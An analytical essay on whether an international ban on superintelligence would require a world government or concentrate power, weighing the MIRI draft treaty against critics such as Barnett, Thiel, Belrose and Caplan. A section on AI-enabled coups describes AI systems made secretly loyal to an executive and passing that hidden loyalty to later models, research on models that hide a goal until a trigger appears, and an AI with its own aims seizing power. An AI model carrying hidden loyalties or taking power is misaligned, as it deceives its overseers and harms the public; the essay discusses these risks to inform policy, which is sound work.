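In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years. A lasting ban would therefore have to bind every country that could build frontier AI. Critics argue that only a world government could enforce such a ban, and that a ban would not justify creating one.

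### What counts as a world government

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines the term as all humankind united under one political authority. Such an authority would have the final say over law in every country and the power to enforce it. None has ever existed. The United Nations is far from being one, since any of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution and it has no army of its own.

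Countries can enforce a common rule without a world government. They can sign a treaty and set up an agency to inspect them, as they did for chemical weapons. The agency reports what it finds, the members decide whether to punish anyone, and any of them can leave. Two great powers can also make a pact and check on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after agreeing in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Or one dominant state can impose a rule on weaker ones. In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the Royal Navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to do so. Although Britain didn't govern Brazil, Brazil had little chance of refusing, and it outlawed the trade that year.

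The main proposals for a global ban would use a treaty, a pact or a mixture of the two. MIRI's draft starts with a pact between the United States and China and adds a treaty for everyone else. A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, spreads power more widely. All members would vote on overall policy. A 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries, would approve surprise inspections by majority vote. The text gives no country a veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. That is fairer to small countries and closer to a world government for AI, but less likely to attract the two countries a ban needs most.

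### Who decides what in the MIRI draft

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, under a director-general whom the council appoints and can dismiss. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The table shows who would decide each step while the council had only its two founders.

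| Step | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Each country | Any country, but outsiders lose access to AI chips and may face sanctions |
| Registering and gathering chips | Each member's own authorities, with inspectors watching | No member |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations | American and Chinese inspectors | Inspectors from either country |
| Selling chipmaking machines | The council | The United States or China |
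| Surprise inspection | The council | The United States or China; the inspected country can reject particular inspectors |
| Sanctions | The council can call for them | Each member, since the council can only call |
| Sabotage or military attack | Any member | Nobody beforehand; the council reviews it afterwards |
| Changing the agreement | The council | The United States or China |

Members would first have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the draft's 16-H100 limit and move it into a declared building, though an appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest. Officials would examine sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use, and interview the technicians who build data centres. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a large cluster is hard to hide. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity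 as a large cluster, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre.

The next table shows why the draft concentrates on large clusters. It gives MIRI's times for reaching 10²⁴ calculations, the draft's limit. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations would take 100 times as long.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | How hard to find, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
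| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

With current methods, the clusters that are hardest to find are too slow to train the largest models. Anyone evading the ban could try to link many small clusters, so the draft restricts research on how to do that.

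Inspectors, cameras and power meters would then check what the registered chips were doing. If the technical body couldn't tell what a chip was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which would make it easier for both governments to sign but would leave a gap where a government would be likely to hide a secret project. The technical body would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of manufacturers would make this easier, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Taiwan, which China claims, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but the technical body would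 normally refuse permission to sell them to non-members.

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If unsatisfied, it could ask the council for a surprise inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them much easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, China and the United States could each veto inspections of sites in their own country. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, or on whistleblowers.

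If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. A member with credible evidence could do this without the council's permission, even to a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but members of the MIRI agreement would have to tolerate a similar strike on a data centre if it was necessary and proportionate.

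The United States and China would be equals under this pact. Neither could outvote the other, and the ban would last only as long as both wanted it. Other members would have much less freedom. They could recommend amendments, but the council could adopt changes without their consent. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much more restrictive than an ordinary right to withdraw, especially for the Netherlands, where the chipmaking-machine manufacturer ASML is based.

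The arrangement is still not a world government, because nobody could compel its two strongest members and it would leave other countries' taxes, courts and armies alone. But a Brazilian or Dutch critic could fairly call it joint dominance by two states over one technology.

### Barnett's argument about a ban that lasts

The strictest parts of the draft apply to a few thousand researchers and the owners of large clusters. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that a ban could not stay that narrow. Barnett is an AI researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work. He uses "indefinite pause" to mean legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end, which this report calls a ban. He put the chance of such a ban at 10 to 50 per cent.

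He thinks even a short pause might turn into one. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. An AI pause could become permanent too, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe and people afraid of losing their jobs would want to keep the pause. Voters and governments might also be reluctant to lift it for fear that developers would then make a sudden leap, using all the computing power that had become available during the pause.

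Germany's temporary nuclear moratorium did become permanent, but the case is unusual. An earlier government had legislated in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident, so the moratorium took the country back towards its earlier policy. Germany also didn't need a police state to keep its reactors shut. France kept running its own reactors without undermining the German decision, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single country kept developing it.

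Barnett thinks a long ban would need so much force because countries would have a strong incentive to break it. He compares a country that did so to a tax haven. Governments benefit if every country taxes capital at a decent rate, but a country that undercuts the others attracts their money. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, and Barnett suggests that it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. The comparison also offers some encouragement, since more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent in 2021 without a world government, though the United States has since negotiated an exemption for its own companies.

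Falling costs make the problem harder every year. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and that one estimate for image recognition found better algorithms halving the computation needed about every nine months. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves

1/2.5 + 1/0.75 ≈ 1.73

times a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $6,000 in ten years. Millions of people could afford that, and governments could stop them only by watching what people do on their own computers. Barnett concludes that keeping a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take "a global police state", although he admits that he is uncertain. He would rather see licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance.

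Yudkowsky used to think something similar. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that without "an utterly unshakeable regime" he didn't see how any law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". Frontier AI has since come to depend on huge clusters of specialised chips, and his present proposal relies on these being much easier to find than ordinary computers.

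### What happens if the limits leak

Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that its limits on research into chips and algorithms would keep training expensive. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. If progress stopped completely, the $1 billion run would still cost about that much in ten years and need a large data centre.

No ban would stop progress completely. Suppose a fraction f of normal progress continues under a ban. The cost of a $1 billion run would have to halve about ten times to reach $1 million, which many thousands of companies could afford. At the rate above, that would take about 5.75/f years.

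| Share of normal progress that continues | Years until a $1 billion run costs $1 million |
|---|---|
| All of it | 6 |
| Half | 12 |
| A quarter | 23 |
| A tenth | 58 |

These figures are only illustrative, since progress could slow down by itself, or speed up if AI did the research. But they show that the timing depends heavily on how much progress continues despite the ban. A ban that stopped half of all progress would face Barnett's problem within about 12 years, while one that stopped nine-tenths would not face it for more than half a century.

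Nobody knows which of these the MIRI draft would achieve. Barnett thinks better algorithms come mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas researchers share online, which would be hard to stop. But there is evidence that many past gains appear only in very large models, and someone working in secret couldn't test such ideas without thousands of chips.

If the limits failed to stop much of the banned work, governments could tighten them and watch more people, or abandon the ban. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. One commenter on Barnett's essay expected governments to abandon the ban, since people and states would "almost certainly prefer" ending a pause to living under totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about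 a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were common and powerful in the twentieth century.

His answer is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but the commenter seems right about most democracies. If so, a leak is more likely to end the ban. A ban that collapsed after 25 years would disappoint anyone who wanted it to be permanent, but it might satisfy someone who only wanted time for safety research.

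### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom had described a more general form of Barnett's problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his definition of devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

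The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, such as arms races. And people's motives vary so much that a few people would use a destructive technology even if doing so badly harmed them. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* notes that Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question.

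Bostrom thinks the world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance to leave this condition. Preventive policing deals with dangers that anybody could create. Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's best-known example, an imaginary history in which a person can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A treaty between governments would not stop an individual from building one, so the police would have to catch the person before the bomb was finished. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Computers check the recordings, and "freedom officers" look at anything suspicious. He offers this to illustrate what such policing might involve, not as a policy for today.

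Global governance deals with dangers that states create, for example when two powers each gain by striking first. Bostrom says a world government could provide it, but so could a sufficiently powerful dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation between states. He doesn't choose among them.

Frontier AI is still mainly a problem of governance, because only a few companies and countries can build it. An agreement among them with good inspections might be enough. If anyone could train a superintelligence for $6,000, AI would be more like the bomb made with a battery, and no agreement among governments would be enough without the kind of policing Bostrom describes. MIRI's limits on chips and research are meant to keep superintelligence from becoming that easy to build.

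Bostrom's hypothesis is also a problem for some opponents of a ban. If superintelligence is deadly and training it will become cheap, it will become cheap sooner without a ban, so rejecting a ban doesn't avoid the choice between disaster and a police state. Barnett can avoid this problem because he expects AI to turn out well by default, and he says he would consider a police state the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore more about the danger of AI than the danger of world government.

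### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In the 1940s many people thought that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. Barnett recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and this happened without a world government.

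Yudkowsky cites the history of nuclear arms control when opponents say that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. The agency monitors more than 700 declared sites with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and it has no army. The treaty behind it was not the only reason the spread slowed, since South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes largely because the United States both protected and threatened them.

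The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model because it allowed the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, to keep them. A ban on superintelligence would restrain those two countries first, since they lead in AI. The 1987 missile treaty is a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a former missile factory. The treaty lasted about three decades, a long time for an agreement between rivals, though both still had many other missiles. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

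North Korea is the standard counterexample. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have not made it disarm. The treaty may have helped to delay the bomb, and a 21-year delay would be useful for AI. But the world has survived North Korea's bomb, as well as those of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. If the supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, the world would not survive even one failure, so a ban would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has.

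The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying case. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on bad meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but didn't grasp the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

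The convention had no inspectors, so this is evidence against relying on signatures alone, but not against inspections. It also supports MIRI's plan to protect whistleblowers. But it suggests that the limits on research would be hard to enforce. Satellites can see the power supply that a large data centre needs, but a group working on better algorithms can look much like a group doing permitted research, just as a group growing bacteria for weapons can look like an ordinary laboratory.

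Chips are harder to track than uranium in several ways. Bomb-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas the chips that train a frontier model can also run a chatbot or predict the weather. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government that gathered 100,000 of them in one place could train a very large model in a couple of weeks, though the site would be easy to spot. But most chips are out of date or broken within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so a hidden stock of chips becomes much less useful if the chip factories are under control.

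The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much a country could gain by cheating. A nuclear bomb protects a government but costs money to keep and doesn't make anyone rich. A country that secretly built superintelligence might expect both wealth and military dominance. Supporters of a ban reply that it would gain neither, because the superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. That argument would deter a leader who believed it, but one who shared Barnett's optimism would expect a fortune that rivals had agreed not to pursue, and only the fear of detection and attack would hold him back.

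The fear of having its data centres bombed might be enough to make a small country obey a ban. That fear would be much weaker in the United States or China, because nobody could bomb a data centre in either without risking a nuclear war. A world government could solve this problem only if it were stronger than both countries, and neither is likely to submit to such a government without first losing a war.

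## Whether a ban concentrates more power than it prevents

The United States and China could hold alarming power over other countries without setting up a world government. If they knew where every large cluster of AI chips was, and felt free to bomb any data centre where they thought somebody was building superintelligence, no third country could develop advanced AI against their wishes. Some opponents of a ban conclude that it would only move excessive power from a few companies to a few officials.

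### The self-defeat argument

An opponent can put the objection in five steps:

1. If nobody restrains AI development, it will put great power in few hands.
2. A ban can prevent this only if somebody is able to stop everyone from building advanced AI.
3. Whoever can stop everyone holds great power.
4. The people who hold that power may keep it after the danger has passed, extend it to other purposes, or use it to build AI in secret.
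5. So a ban risks creating the concentration of power that it should prevent.

The conclusion follows, but it is only that the risk exists. Almost any institution that restrains powerful people carries a similar risk. Judges can take bribes or jail rivals, but few people want to abolish courts for that reason. For the objection to be decisive, an opponent also has to show that a ban would add more of this risk than it removed.

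The third premise equates the power to forbid with the power to command. An inspector who can close any restaurant in a city can't make its cooks work for him or give orders to the army. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might be able to do both. Still, the inspector could close his enemies' restaurants and spare his friends', and officials who decided which companies could run large clusters of chips could show the same favouritism.

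Most supporters of a ban also have a reason for it other than preventing the concentration of power. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If a ban prevented that but left behind an overbearing inspectorate, it would have achieved his purpose, though with serious harm. That outcome would defeat the purpose of a ban only for people who want one mainly to keep power out of a few hands.

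### Thiel's one-world state

The best-known critic of this kind is Peter Thiel, an American billionaire who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He puts his case in terms of the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in some Christian traditions, will rule the world shortly before its end. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he discussed two stories from the early 1900s in which an Antichrist takes over the world. Neither writer explained why everybody submits to him. Thiel thinks modern weapons provide a reason, because people frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a world state that offers them "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul.

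Thiel sees Bostrom's call for effective global governance as an example of this. He says a government that wanted to stop anyone from programming dangerous AI would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". No rival state would be left to check it, and people who hated it would have nowhere to go, which Thiel compares to "East Germany with no escape".

He also thinks that when technology stops advancing, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and end up under harsher rulers. He regards AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views by a member of the effective altruism movement, which he accuses of helping the Antichrist. The Catholic Herald (2026) reads him as also assuming that new technology keeps creating centres of power and so prevents any one of them from absorbing the rest.

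The point about escape doesn't depend on the theology. About 3.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, but nobody could leave a world state. The premise about technology, however, fits AI badly. Printing presses spread power because thousands of people could afford one, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Thiel also argues that people should fear a world state more than Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". Neglect doesn't show that a danger is large, though it is a good reason to study it.

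Thiel developed the theory in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's legionnaires. This is unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants to stop one line of research by treaty. In the same lectures, Thiel called the American empire the natural candidate both for the Antichrist and for the power that holds him back. This weakens his argument, because if the United States could become the one-world state, it might do so by winning the race to superintelligence, with no treaty to stop it.

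In a July 2026 essay for the religious journal *First Things*, Thiel and Sam Wolfe present the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who talks about safety and builds worldwide systems of regulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this describes everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments. That is a fair warning about Thiel's motives, though an investor can be right about a danger to his own investments. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody need ask whether a particular regulation is well designed or distinguish a narrow treaty from a world state.

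### The quarrel with Pope Leo XIV

Thiel's most prominent target was Pope Leo XIV, who devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to AI and called for robust regulation and a slowdown. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel told an audience in Aspen, Colorado, that this made Leo inadvertently a "Chinese communist agent", because American policymakers might heed the encyclical and Chinese leaders would not. Thiel made the same complaint in September, saying, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope" (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*).

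Pope Leo answered this question indirectly. Winfield, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, reports that Leo told journalists on a flight from France that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet and discuss what was happening. He was asking existing powers to talk to one another, without asking for a ruler over them all.

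Other Catholics criticized Thiel more bluntly. Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan to repeat the lectures near the Vatican to "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, told the National Catholic Reporter that Francis and Leo had moved Catholic politics in an anti-authoritarian direction. He thought Thiel's attacks on the left would help authoritarians on the right.

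Thiel's two complaints, that a ban would slow only the United States and that it would lead to a world state, don't fit together well. If China ignores every appeal, a ban will bind only part of the world and won't produce a world state. If China signs, the rules will slow China too. Each outcome might be bad, but they can't both happen, so the more confident Thiel is that China will refuse, the less he needs to fear a global regulator.

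### Belrose on tyranny and sudden jumps

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, avoids this inconsistency by treating the two dangers as alternatives. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argues that governments probably can't agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Her second claim relies on Barnett's argument that a long ban would require a police state, so it also depends on his assumption that the limits on research would fail.

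Her own main contribution concerns what happens when a pause ends. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models but let chips keep improving. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. AI might leap ahead in a few months, leaving people little time to notice mistakes and giving great power to whoever made the leap.

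Governments could avoid the leap by raising the limit gradually, but this would take a long time. After ten years, developers with an unchanged budget could afford 16 times the permitted computation, which is four doublings. If the limit then doubled every year while chips kept improving by 0.4 of a doubling a year, it would catch up after

4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 years.

Belrose doubts that real governments would keep to a careful schedule for so long. She expects the decision to lift a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

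In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, PauseAI calls this a serious concern and says it would also pause relevant improvements in chips and keep the pause in place until people knew how to build AI safely. One reader of Belrose's essay called her version of a pause a "giant straw man" because she assumed a temporary pause in some countries, whereas supporters wanted a stopgap while governments agreed on stronger international rules. The reader was right about what supporters wanted, but Belrose was writing about the pause they were likely to get.

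The possibility of a jump matters to the self-defeat argument because someone would be first when a ban ended. The governments that had supervised the chips would know where to find them, employ people who understood them, and have a say in when the ban ended. An ordinary company or a small country would have none of these advantages.

### Powers that never end

The American economist Bryan Caplan gave an earlier warning in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan asked why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, didn't last longer. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese governments loosened their control after Stalin and Mao died, partly because later leaders lost faith in the system and could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian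 world government would face no foreign army, and its leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own.

Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall at all. He didn't claim that these guesses were precise, but his fear clearly depends largely on countries merging, which a treaty between the United States and China wouldn't require. But he also worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday might be used to justify a world government, and asked people who want countries to unite against such threats to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

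Robin Hanson, another American economist, doubts that a pause would ever end. He writes that past efforts like this have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". The record is mixed, because Germany's nuclear moratorium became permanent but the biologists' pause on DNA experiments did not. A pause makes most sense if a breakthrough in controlling AI is coming soon, and Hanson sees little reason to expect one.

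Some people who favour delay have considered very long ones. Barnett recalls in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the philosopher William MacAskill suggested a pause of perhaps "a million years". Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it lowered the risk of losing humanity's future by a single percentage point. Nobody can promise that an institution will stay honest for even a hundred years.

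Hanson also opposes a pause for reasons that many people won't share. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill everybody soon, and that a successful civilisation of AIs would be very valuable even without people. One of his readers asked why centuries of stagnation under a bad bureaucracy would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. Stagnation wouldn't be worse for anyone who thinks collapse is the likely alternative.

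### What supporters of a ban reply

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that states already have the power to ban dangerous technology. On their book's website, in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they call one more forbidden research programme "a drop in the bucket" for governments that regulate an enormous number of things. They again compare an AI treaty to nuclear treaties, which didn't lead to totalitarianism. They also want the ban to bind governments as well as companies, so that nobody builds superintelligence.

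This seems right about domestic law. A country that already licenses pharmacists and outlaws nerve gas will not become a dictatorship by limiting training runs. The argument is less convincing about the international powers in the MIRI draft. Foreign officials could question researchers, and a member could attack a data centre in a country that had never signed. The United States and China already have the missiles, but the agreement would permit their use in a new kind of case.

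A ban would also give its enforcers information about where the world's large chip clusters are. Registering those clusters and gathering them into declared buildings would make cheating harder, but it would also help anyone who wanted to seize most of the world's computing power quickly.

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their proposal creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the risk is greater on the present course, where governments could use AI for mass surveillance and propaganda, but they don't try to measure either risk.

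Supporters of a ban also argue that without one, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. That number is a guess, but it isn't absurd, because a chief executive and a few trusted colleagues might be the only people with full access to a company's best model, and a president might be able to order them to hand it over. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect that nobody would control superintelligence. They can still use the argument against opponents who believe engineers will learn to make AI obey, since it matters more who gives the orders when AI follows them more reliably.

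### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how so few people could take over a state. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow put the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest and sent tanks into the city. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials that obeyed only him would not face such refusals. Strikes would also be much less effective, because he could replace the strikers.

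The loyalty could be hidden. A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and after a few generations the army might buy one of them. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but nobody has shown that a secret loyalty could last through this process and still be present in a model an army uses.

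A small group might also keep the best AI for itself. Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips to perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of the human brain's capacity range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

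copies of a human expert at once. Its executives could set them to design weapons, hack into military robots or search a constitution for loopholes. They might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards rather than a ban. They say developers should build models that refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. They believe these measures could make the risk very low if work on them begins early enough.

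The paper shows how a coup could happen, but not how likely one is or how many people in power would attempt one. It also assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant skills. Anyone who uses the paper to support a ban must also show that the milder safeguards would fail. On the other side, Thiel, Belrose and Caplan explain how people could misuse a body that exists to prevent disasters, but they give no example of a treaty on a single technology that grew into a tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 without becoming one.

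Some writers also propose preventing concentration by spreading AI more widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" among the main dangers of rapid progress. They want to distribute data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. Derek Levine, writing in Asia Times, likewise thinks the answer to concentrated control is more competition and openness, not a slowdown.

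More competition would make a coup harder but might make an accident more likely. If each of ten laboratories independently ran a 1 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

The risks wouldn't be independent, because laboratories copy one another's methods. Even so, someone who fears both tyranny and extinction can't simply ask for as many laboratories as possible.

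### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Suppose the opponents are right that a ban would make lasting tyranny more likely. It might still be worth having, if it made extinction much less likely. Let e be the amount by which a ban lowers the chance of extinction and t the amount by which it raises the chance of a lasting worldwide tyranny. Let E and T stand for how bad each outcome would be. If nothing else mattered, a ban would be better whenever

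e × E > t × T.

For example, suppose a ban would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 4 per cent and raise the chance of tyranny from 3 to 6 per cent. Then e is 6 percentage points and t is 3, so the ban is better unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as extinction. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much the answer changes when they do.

| Assumption | Chance of extinction | Chance of lasting tyranny | A ban is worse if tyranny is more than |
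|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% → 4% | 3% → 6% | twice as bad as extinction |
| The ban leaks | 10% → 8% | 3% → 6% | two-thirds as bad |
| Enforcement is brutal | 10% → 4% | 3% → 15% | half as bad |
| AI is fairly safe anyway | 1% → 0.4% | 3% → 6% | one-fifth as bad |

People also disagree about whether tyranny or extinction would be worse. Under a tyranny, people can still fall in love and bring up children, and their descendants may one day be free, while extinction ends all of that. But a tyranny could make billions of people miserable for generations, and anyone who thinks most of those lives would be worse than no life at all should fear tyranny more.

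Much depends on how long the tyranny lasts. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of ending within 69 years, about the lifetime of the Soviet Union. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, reaching even odds would take about 6,900 years. The shorter tyranny would be a terrible episode in human history, but the longer one could amount to lock-in, a political order so secure that nobody can later reverse it.

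Even if a ban made tyranny more likely, it might make it shorter. Davidson and colleagues fear permanent rule mainly because AI loyal to a ruler could replace all his human helpers and pursue his aims long after his death. A tyrant who obeyed the ban would still need soldiers, who might desert him, and successors, who might disagree with him. If that made tyrannies under a ban half as bad on average, doubling their probability from 3 to 6 per cent would leave the expected harm from tyranny unchanged. But existing AI already helps governments watch people, and a tyrant who controlled the inspectors could break the ban.

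The formula leaves out the cures and other benefits that a ban would delay. It also treats a tyranny that campaigners helped to create as no worse than one they failed to prevent. If someone thinks tyranny and extinction are equally bad, but counts the added risk of tyranny double because campaigners would be responsible for it, the first case in the table is exactly balanced.

### If a ban makes tyranny less likely

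The calculation is much simpler if a ban would lower the overall risk of tyranny. A ban removes some of this risk by keeping superintelligence away from would-be dictators, and adds some by creating a powerful inspectorate. In the first example, it might remove 2 percentage points and add 5, raising the total from 3 to 6 per cent. If it added only 1, the total would fall to 2 per cent. The ban would then reduce both dangers, and nobody would have to decide which is worse. An opponent could still object to the loss of AI's benefits, but not on the ground that a ban concentrates power.

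Somebody who can't tell which example is nearer the truth can give each a probability. If p is the chance that a ban raises the risk of tyranny by 3 points, and otherwise it lowers the risk by 1, the expected change in percentage points is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

This is positive when p is above 25 per cent. At even odds, the ban is expected to raise the risk of tyranny by 1 point and lower the risk of extinction by 6 points, so it is better unless tyranny is more than six times as bad as extinction. The self-defeat argument can therefore count against a ban even when self-defeat is uncertain, but a modest probability that a ban would make things worse is not enough to reject it.

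Preventing coups may also prevent some extinctions. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a person who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the job and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then very easily take power from him. The same applies to inspectors who secretly build a superintelligence, so a corrupt ban could make both a coup and extinction more likely than no ban would.

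### Safeguards and how they could fail

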